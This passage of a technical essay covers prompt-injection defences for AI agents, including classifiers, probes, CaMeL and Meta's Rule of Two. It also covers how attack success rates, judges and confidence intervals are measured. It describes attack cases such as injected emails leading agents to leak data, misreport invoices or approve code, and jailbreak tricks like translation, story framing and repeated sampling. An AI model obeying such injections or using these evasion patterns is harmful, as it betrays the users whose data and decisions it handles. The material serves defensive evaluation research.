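If a classifier misses 10% of injections, the agent obeys 10%, and the two failures are independent, then 10% × 10% = 1% of injections succeed. If the classifier misses exactly the injections that the agent obeys, 10% succeed and the classifier adds no protection.

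*Prompt Guard 86M*, the documentation for Meta's first version, says that the elaborate prompts needed to defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier to detect. An injection that looks like ordinary office correspondence is more worrying, since its ordinary appearance may fool both the model and the classifier. Two classifiers can also have different weaknesses. In the AgentDojo tests, the two sets of attacks that Prompt Guard handled worst succeeded only 0.7% and 4.3% of the time against PIGuard, another classifier, but PIGuard let through some of the plain attacks that Prompt Guard always stopped. Running both would probably stop more attacks but discard more data.

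Anthropic used the automated attacker Shade to test Claude Opus 5 with and without what the company calls probes, making 200 attempts per scenario. The probes, which many of its products use, inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The table also includes Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic doesn't offer on its consumer website. All three models used extended thinking.

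| Environment | Model | Successful attempts: no probes → probes | Scenarios breached: no probes → probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 |

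The attacks that worked on Mythos 5 were probably ones that the probes also tended to miss. In coding, the probes cut the attack success rates of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 by roughly 70%, but Mythos 5's by only 9%. If the probes failed independently of the model, they would cut every model's rate in an environment by about the same fraction. Mythos 5's figures come from about 36 successes without probes and 33 with them, so chance plays a part, but a 70% cut would have left only about 11.

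In computer use, the probes roughly halved Opus 5's attack success rate, but attacks still succeeded in one scenario, in 7 of 200 attempts (3.5%). At that rate, an attacker needs about 20 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 9 without the probes.

### The browser result

Some of Anthropic's products also offer "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic expects the probes and the classifier to fail independently because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. In the browser test, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, auto mode cut Opus 5's attack success rate from 3.70% to zero.

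The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that Opus 5's zero attack success rate depends on auto mode. Results for other models suggest that the safeguards account for most of the protection. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

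The results for these two models are also better evidence about auto mode than the Opus 5 results. About 48 attacks worked on the unprotected Opus 5, so a safeguard that missed one attack in 50 would still have a good chance of stopping them all. Nearly 800 attacks worked on the other two models without protection, and auto mode let one through. Anthropic doesn't say whether the professionals who wrote the attacks could practise against auto mode, and the test didn't measure how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions. Auto mode still depends on models' judgement at every stage, so an attack that makes the agent do something that looks like normal work, such as sending a file to a plausible recipient, might get past the agent and both classifiers.

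### CaMeL: planning before reading

A restriction in ordinary software doesn't need to detect an attack. A sandbox can stop an agent from reaching certain files or networks. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the agent is allowed to send email, an injection can still make it send private data in a plausible message. The software needs to track where each piece of data came from as well as which tools the agent may use.

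CaMeL, a 2025 system from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tracks this. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
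2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the address isn't on the user's trusted list, it asks the user to approve the message.

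An injection in the email can't add a step, because the plan already exists, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no tags, would have sent the reminder to the attacker. In CaMeL, the policy check catches the change.

This makes random variation much less important. The quarantined model may return the wrong address on one run in 50, or only when the email contains a particular token, but the address carries the same tag and goes through the same check on every run. The privileged model's plan can also vary between runs, which may make the assistant less reliable, but the attacker cannot influence the plan.

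*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. In the tests by He and colleagues, 1.7% of attacks still succeeded, possibly because an injection can change any value that the policy allows. For example, if the policy trusts everyone in the company, an injection could send a document to the wrong colleague.

### What CaMeL costs

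Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the user has to decide, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. A confirmation box relies on the user's judgement instead of the model's, and that can fail too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

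CaMeL works well when the assistant can plan every step before reading anything. It is less suited to a request like "do what my manager's email says", where the user wants the email to determine the steps, because CaMeL prevents that. Qwen3-4B finished 57.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. Under attack, it finished 37.0% with CaMeL and 44.5% without it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, covers a wider set of designs that also give up an agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks in return for security.

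Because CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, it can discover a forbidden step only after doing all the work that leads up to it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security agent that must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL would notice the missing approval at the last step. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every state the program could reach, then checks rules such as

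Always(computer disconnected ⇒ approval given)

before anything runs. If a rule fails, the software shows the privileged model how, so that it can repair the plan. The method treats a loop as something that might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a simpler limit, which needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

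- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant with all three properties can read a spammer's instruction, collect private messages and send them out. The operator can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test account with no private data. Without C, it can write drafts, but a person must approve each one unless it goes to a trusted recipient. The rule doesn't change p, but it limits what a bypass can achieve.

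Each choice removes something that users want. An assistant that ignores strangers can't handle a first message from a customer, and one without access to the inbox can do little of an email assistant's work. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents, such as those that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions, will be hard to fit within the rule. An agent can change its combination during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch must be permanent because an injection from the web may still be in the agent's context.

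The rule can also fail when an agent follows it. A trusted friend may forward a hostile message, so text from a trusted sender isn't always safe. An agent with A and C but no private data could still send spam, a threat that Meta says the rule doesn't address.

Neither the Rule of Two nor CaMeL can guarantee an accurate summary. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an injected instruction to describe a fraudulent invoice as approved, and the assistant follows it. The assistant sends nothing and calls no forbidden tool, so neither defence intervenes. The user may then pay the invoice. The consequences of a false summary depend on what the user does next, although Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome. Showing the original email beside the summary would help, as would a payment system that checks invoices independently.

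### Can prompt injection be solved?

In December 2025, David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and OpenAI both doubted that prompt injection would ever be completely fixed. David C advised buyers to distrust products that claim to stop it, and suggested that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose owners can't accept the remaining risk. OpenAI compared the problem to scams and social engineering, but was optimistic that continual testing and retraining would keep reducing the risk.

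Results in both the coding and browser tests have improved greatly since then. The improvements support OpenAI's optimism but do not contradict either statement, because a measured rate of zero applies only to the attacks tested.

Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is useless in security because attackers will look for the other 1%. That seems right for an agent that can move money without approval, but too strict for one that sorts newsletters. Even a tiny attack success rate produces some breaches when enough agents read the same text, and the damage depends on what the hijacked agents can do.

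For this reason, both organisations also recommend restricting agents' powers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it is processing that person's text. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let the stranger do.

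## What counts as a successful attack, and who decides?

To calculate an attack success rate, a tester has to decide whether each attempt succeeded and how to combine the results into a percentage. Testers make both decisions differently, so two testers can report very different rates for the same model behavior.

### Four rates from one set of results

Suppose a tester tries each of three injections against an email assistant four times in each of five scenarios. The table shows how many attempts in each set of four succeeded (the figures are invented).

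| Attacker's goal | Injection A | Injection B | Injection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward a contract | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete a meeting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share a folder | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Reply to a stranger | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Change a password | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All of the following figures are "attack success rates" for these results.

| Success rate | A | B | C | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
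| Share of scenarios breached at least once in 4 attempts | 60% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of scenarios breached in all 4 attempts | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Injection B succeeds most often per attempt but breaches the fewest scenarios, and the reverse is true of injection C.

The share of attempts that succeed shows how many breaches to expect when one injection reaches many agents like those tested. The share of scenarios breached at least once (any-of-k, for k attempts) measures exposure to a persistent attacker. Injection C never works more than one time in four, but an attacker who can retry it would breach four of the five scenarios.

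The share breached in every attempt (all-of-k) measures how reliable an attack is. This matters to an attacker who has only one chance at the real target, and to a developer who wants an attack they can reproduce on demand. A low all-of-k rate is weak evidence of safety, since injection C scores 0% on this measure.

The best result over several attacks shows what an attacker could achieve by knowing which one works best against the product. It can only rise as the tester adds attacks, and part of the rise may be luck, so the tester should rerun the best attack on new scenarios. The best result can also understate the danger, because someone who tried all three injections in every scenario would breach all five scenarios, which no single injection does.

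Real tests show the same divergence. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used one model to write injections and another to score them, on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. They ran this attack with four random seeds and tested each resulting injection six times. Against GPT-5, injections tailored to each pair succeeded in 4.5% of attempts, and injections meant to work across many tasks in 4.7%. But the tailored injections succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs, compared with 30.0% for the general ones.

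*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, counts an attack as successful in its "attack success rate" if any of k attempts works, and it reports first-attempt success separately. A reader who sees only the headline percentage can't tell which convention a test followed.

### When are two rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, however large the trial. For an attack, the quantity depends on what counts as success, the attacker's goals, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts are allowed.

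A 2023 jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues left each harmful request unchanged and varied the sampling settings of Llama 2 13B Chat. It reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the request. But the study's method drew 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one reply per request. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent draws would produce at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The 89% is therefore close to the rate of getting at least one harmful reply in 392 tries, and comparing it with a single-reply rate doesn't show which attack is better.

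To test whether the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies from each of the 49 settings for 100 requests. The average success rate for a single reply was mostly flat, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. So most of the apparent benefit of varying the settings came from drawing many varied replies and counting any success.

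Repeating an unmodified request can also rival a jailbreak. Another study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries at each of 160 requests, and the best method had an 88% success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat. The same study tried each unmodified request once, and 31% succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 5-point gap is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that much of the jailbreak's advantage came from its extra tries.

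The number of attempts allowed can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares a method that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Against the open-weight model Vicuna 7B, rewriting led 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 replies and the story method drew one. With at most five replies each, the story method led 66% to 16%. The five-reply limit also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

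Valid measurement requires suitable test cases as well as equal conditions. The study of 17 jailbreaks used ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities as evidence that models broke OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read those requests and judged that answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case, while seven were debatable and two clearly wouldn't violate it. An injection test has the same flaw if the attacker's goal is something the user would have been happy for the agent to do.

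### What different judges look for

An injected instruction to forward a contract has to get past any classifier, get the model to follow it, and lead to a working call to the email tool. Testers measure success at different stages. *AttackEval* (2026) counts a prompt as successful once it passes the defence's filter, whatever the model then does with it. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether the output is relevant to the injected task and whether it is a refusal. AgentDojo checks whether the email was sent.

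AgentDojo uses a program to judge whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the state of the environment after the run. The program always gives the same verdict for the same state, and a convincing but false reply from the agent doesn't change it. But the program detects only what its programmer thought to specify. A check for an email to one address would miss a contract that the agent posted to a shared folder. The program also can't determine whether a summary is misleading.

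Keyword matching is consistent but checks only wording. In jailbreak tests, it usually counts any reply without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a success. A model used as a judge can assess meaning, but it may misread a reply or judge the same reply differently between runs. People can take context into account, but they are slow and need clear criteria to agree.

Nguyen and colleagues applied three automated judges to jailbreaks. The keyword judge checked for refusal phrases. The classifier was a small model trained on people's preferences between answers. The third judge, the general-purpose model Qwen3-30B, scored how specific and convincing each reply was and gave refusals zero. The first three rows of the table average results for 50 requests on each of three models. In the last row, Llama 2 7B Chat answered each of the same 50 unchanged requests 100 times, and a request counted as a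 success if any reply passed.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack, 100 replies per request | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of eight attacks according to both the keyword judge and the classifier, but the least successful according to Qwen3-30B. This is probably because Vicuna often just translated the request back into English, as it did in 31 of the 50 replies chosen for the classifier. Such a reply contains no refusal, so the keyword judge counts it as a success, but it gives the attacker nothing. The classifier counted 40 of those 50 replies as successes, so at least 21 of its successes were translations.

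No judge in the table is consistently stricter than the others. On the science-fiction attack, the classifier rejected every reply and Qwen3-30B accepted more than a third. When there were multiple replies, the classifier judged only one, which another model had selected, while Qwen3-30B scored them all and kept the highest score. The table therefore compares whole judging procedures, and without independent labels it can't show each judge's error rate.

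In the last row, repetition raised the success rate even under the strictest automated judge, Qwen3-30B. When Llama 2 answered each unchanged request once, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. After 100 replies to each request, it was 50% under Qwen3-30B. A manual review put the figure at about 42%, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the review as informal and subjective. Some of the replies that passed the other judges were incoherent text containing words from the request.

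### Judging injections in agents

Most research on judges concerns jailbreaks, and its percentages don't carry over to prompt injection. Keyword matching would probably do worse on injections, because an agent that resists one rarely writes a refusal. Other judgements become easier, because whether an agent sent an email is a matter of fact, while people may disagree about whether a text is harmful. The arithmetic of repeated attempts and judge errors applies to both kinds of attack.

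Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the agent's first response and score how far the agent seemed to intend to follow the injection. They then compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's checks of what the agent had done. The last two columns below are calculated from the other three.

| Agent's model | Successes the judge recognised (recall) | Reported successes that were real (precision) | Verdicts that were correct | Success rate according to the judge | Success rate according to AgentDojo |
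|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 52.3% | 53.1% | about 98% | about 51% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 29.4% | 85.9% | about 20% | about 6% |

The judge called almost every attack on Qwen3-4B a success, so its verdicts contained hardly any information. It was right more often about attacks on GPT-5, mainly because most of them failed and it labelled most of those failures correctly. It still overstated the success rate more than threefold.

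The mismatch arises partly because the judge's scores guided the search for better injections, so partial progress earned credit. The judge also scored the agent's first response, which doesn't show whether the agent would complete the action. A model that reads the full record of tool calls might be much more accurate. But someone who used this judge's verdicts as final results would report an agent's promise to forward a contract as a leak.

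### How judge errors add up

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge reports. If α is the true success rate, then on average

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

Using the same judge for every system can still produce an unfair comparison, even if its overall accuracy is the same on each. For example, two systems might both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, it reports a success rate of 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the second, it reports 46%.

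Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. In a jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rates under a rule-based judge were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False positives do more damage when one success in k attempts counts as a breach, because every failed attempt gives the judge another chance to report a success wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly mark about 39.5% of scenarios as breached after 50 attempts each, even if no attack had worked. After 200 attempts, the number allowed in Anthropic's coding tests, it would wrongly mark 87%. Keeping that figure below 1% would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 20,000. These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent.

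The judge's real errors may cluster in a few scenarios, as successful attacks do. If the judge were always wrong on the same 1% of scenarios and never on the rest, the total would stay at 1%.

Missed successes have much less effect on an any-of-k rate. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and a judge recognises 80% of its successes, with no false positives. Over 50 attempts, the judge has an 87% chance of reporting at least one success, close to the true 92% chance that one occurs. Missed successes matter most for an all-of-k rate. If an attack always works and the judge misses 5% of successes, it will count all ten of ten attempts as successes only 60% of the time.

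*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model judges in jailbreak tests, shows how much false positives can distort a ranking. One attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request until the judge flags a reply as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but fell to last place after each attack's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision on that attack. In the study, results became more reliable when testers collected several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. In an agent test, a model could pick out the suspicious runs and a program could then check what the agent did in each.

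### Judging the same attack ten times

One possible remedy for an inconsistent judge is to ask it for several verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues tried this with two versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or harmful. They tested four jailbreak methods on five open-weight models and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, a method in which one model keeps revising the request, fell from 96% to 80%.

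In their abstract, Monteuuis and colleagues report that the success rate drops by up to 30 points when a jailbreak has to succeed more than once. But with the judge's temperature at zero, every curve was flat, and ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. They conclude in their results that the judge's randomness caused the entire decline. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a sampled judge is inconsistent, but not that the attacks themselves are unreliable. Measuring an attack's reliability requires running the attack again for each verdict and using a judge that applies the same standard every time.

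The paper also contradicts itself on the effect of the judge's temperature. According to the introduction, raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate for a single verdict by up to 54 points. In the results, the 54-point change is a fall, from 86% to 32%, and it occurs when an attack needs ten "harmful" verdicts out of ten to count as a success. A fall makes more sense under that rule, because a borderline reply that the judge calls harmful half the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten such verdicts in a row. With a single verdict, noise can raise or lower the success rate.

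The size of these effects is uncertain. The results section mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are based on 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. Nearly all the rates and differences in the paper are multiples of 2 points, which would fit ten prompts with five random seeds each.

Setting a judge's temperature to zero removes most of this noise, but a deterministic judge will repeat any mistake it makes. If the judge runs on a commercial model, its verdicts may still vary. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero, replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. A tester can check whether a judge's verdicts vary by submitting some saved replies to it twice.

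### What happens without an attack?

A model sometimes does what the attacker wants without being attacked. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections hidden in long documents, including code changes that a model had to approve or reject. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes when they contained no injection, and also 27% when they contained the simplest injection, which just added an instruction to approve. A tester who hadn't measured the no-attack rate would have reported a 27% success rate for an injection that apparently had no effect.

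An injection that posed as a message from a senior engineer raised approvals to 89%. If it never turned an approval into a rejection, it changed the outcome for

(0.89 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27) ≈ 85%

of the code changes that GPT-4o would otherwise have rejected. The baseline matters less when the goal is something a model would hardly ever do unprompted. In the email test, where the attacker wanted a particular link in the summary, GPT-4o's no-attack rate was 0%.

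A defence can also change the baseline. With no injection, Llama 3.1 8B approved 13% of the code changes without a defence and 29% when the prompt contained a written warning, so the tester needs a separate no-attack run for each defence.

The baseline also needs as many attempts as the attack. Without any injection, a model that approved each change with an independent probability of 27% per run would approve 96% of the changes at least once in ten runs. If a test allows an attack five replies, Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified request with both one attempt and five.

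Comparing the same document with and without an injection shows which decisions changed. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) does this for models that review scientific papers. It takes papers that scored below 8 in a clean review and counts how many scored higher with an injection. But if the model's scores vary between runs, some papers scored low by chance, and their scores would tend to rise on a second review anyway. A second clean review of the same papers would show how much increase to expect without an attack.

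A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent can't do the attacker's task. AgentDojo tests for this by giving the agent the same task as an ordinary user request. Hofer and colleagues found Gemma 3 4B harder to hijack than Qwen3-4B, but Gemma also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so some of the attacks on it may have failed because it couldn't follow complicated instructions.

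## How many runs does a reliable measurement need?

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. Suppose a tester sends one injection to an email assistant ten times, in a fresh session each time, and it fails every time. The measured rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be 20%, because an injection that works 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

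### What a string of blocked attempts rules out

If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Runs, all blocked | Exact upper bound | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The 95% describes the method, not this particular injection. If a tester always calculates the bound this way, the true p will be above it at most 5% of the time.

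The same formula gives the number of runs needed to catch a rare bypass. An injection that works 1% of the time needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one that works 0.1% of the time needs 2,995.

Published tests often use far fewer runs than this. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, reports that studies of language models as autonomous hackers typically ran each model 1 to 10 times. Erdem ran each of four models 100 times against the same deliberately vulnerable server. Even 100 runs leave an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way on a rate near 50%.

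Of the 1,135 calls to Claude in Erdem's logs, 91 failed because Anthropic's service was overloaded, and an early draft of the paper counted these failures as refusals. Counting server errors as blocked attacks in an injection test would likewise make the defence look better than it is, so n should include only completed attempts.

### An interval for small counts

When some attempts succeed, the tester needs a range with two ends, a 95% confidence interval. For c successes in n runs, the usual formula is

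p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n), where p̂ = c ÷ n.

This method relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. It fails badly for rare bypasses. If all ten attempts are blocked, it gives 0% ± 0%, even though ten blocked attempts don't prove that the assistant is immune.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tests whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

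[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval is an older alternative. It includes every value of p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or above the observed one and at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or below it.

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
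| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

The Clopper-Pearson limit for 0 of 10 is higher than the 25.9% in the earlier table because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. But they drew the true rates in that simulation evenly from 0 to 1, and injection success rates are often close to zero. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, so it seems the better choice for deciding whether a product is safe enough to release.

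### Why 2,800 attempts are not 2,800 observations

These formulas all assume that runs are independent and have the same p. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, Shade made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, for a total of 2,800. The table shows the results from the July system card.

| Configuration | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, no probes | 15 (0.54%) | 1 of 14 |
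| Thinking, probes | 7 (0.25%) | 1 of 14 |
| "Without thinking", no probes | 11 (0.39%) | 1 of 14 |
| "Without thinking", probes | 12 (0.43%) | 1 of 14 |

In the last two rows, one more attack succeeded with the probes than without them, a difference Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise. The first and third rows may be two tests of the same configuration, since the model could also think in the runs mislabelled "without thinking", yet they gave 15 and 11 successes.

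The uncertainty in the 0.54% depends on whether it describes performance on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions. These need different intervals, as NIST explains in *New Report*, its summary of work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, sets out a statistical framework for NIST.

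For these 14 scenarios alone, only the randomness of the runs matters. It gives the average a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. (The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% interval extends about two of them either way.)

If the result is meant to describe computer use in general, the scenarios are themselves a sample, so a tester has 14 observations, one of 7.5% and 13 of zero. Their standard deviation is 2.0 points, and dividing by √14 gives a standard error of 0.54 points, about four times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of calculation, called clustering, whenever observations come in related groups. Clustering tripled the standard error in one reading test that had several questions about each passage.

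Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. For groups of m runs each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike runs in the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs in different groups and 1 if they always agree. The Opus 5 figures imply a ρ of only about 0.07. But with 200 runs per scenario, that makes the design effect about 15, so the 2,800 attempts contain roughly as much information as 186 independent ones.

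Even the clustered calculation is doubtful here. Its interval runs from −0.5% to 1.6%, although a rate can't be negative, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are unreliable when the sample is small. Counting scenarios is safer. Shade breached one of 14, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.2% to 33.9%. The share of similar scenarios that Shade would breach within 200 attempts could therefore be anywhere from almost none to about a third.

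In the browser test with auto mode, no attack succeeded in 129 environments with ten attempts each. This puts an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar environments that the same attackers would breach within ten attempts. The bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent, but 2.3% if the ten attempts in each environment always had the same result. Both bounds also depend on the environments being a random sample of real use, although Anthropic selected them.

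Scenarios can form groups too. A tester might write ten emails and make ten versions of each by changing names and dates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied the same design with math problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates, with ten variants of each. Results from 15 other questions predicted this increase almost exactly, so a tester can estimate how much reusing templates will increase the standard deviation before running the full test.

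### Estimating success within k attempts

Suppose a tester has made 20 runs of one injection in one scenario, one of which succeeded, and wants the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts. Putting the measured 5% into the formula for repeated attempts gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The standard estimator gives a different answer:

P(success within k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimator is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain at least one success. With n = 20, c = 1 and k = 10, it gives

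1 − C(19, 10) ÷ C(20, 10) = 1 − 92,378 ÷ 184,756 = 50%,

because a random half of the runs has an even chance of including the one success.

The second answer is preferable because its method is more accurate on average. If the true p is 5%, the true chance of success within ten attempts is 40.1%. Over many repetitions of the 20-run test, the estimator averages 40.1%, while the simple formula averages 33.6%. The simple formula averages too low because the chance of success within ten attempts rises more slowly as p increases, so overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

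*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the pass@k estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on code generation, where a success is a program that works. The estimator needs at least k runs, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) suggests two to four times k for a stable result. Although the estimator is right on average, it can be imprecise for a single scenario. For example, after 1 success in 20 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval implies a 1% to 94% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

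A tester with several scenarios should apply the estimator to each scenario and average the results. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this for ordinary benchmark tasks and takes standard errors across tasks. For the 15 successes against Opus 5, averaging by scenario gives a 7% chance of success within 100 attempts, while pooling all the runs first gives 42%.

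The estimator does not cover adaptive attackers. It treats every set of k runs as equally likely, whatever their order, but an adaptive attacker's tenth attempt depends on the first nine. If the attacker needs 150 attempts to find a working text and then succeeds on the remaining 50, the estimator gives a 95% chance of success within ten attempts. The true chance for an attacker who starts over could be close to zero. To measure it, the tester has to restart the attacker many times, allow ten attempts each time, and count each series of attempts as one run.

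### Dividing a fixed budget

Evaluators of injections mostly have to adapt advice written for ordinary benchmarks. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, puts adversarial testing of safeguards outside its scope. Miller's analysis of variance is a useful starting point. With S independent scenarios and K runs of each,

variance of the average = (V_between + V_within ÷ K) ÷ S,

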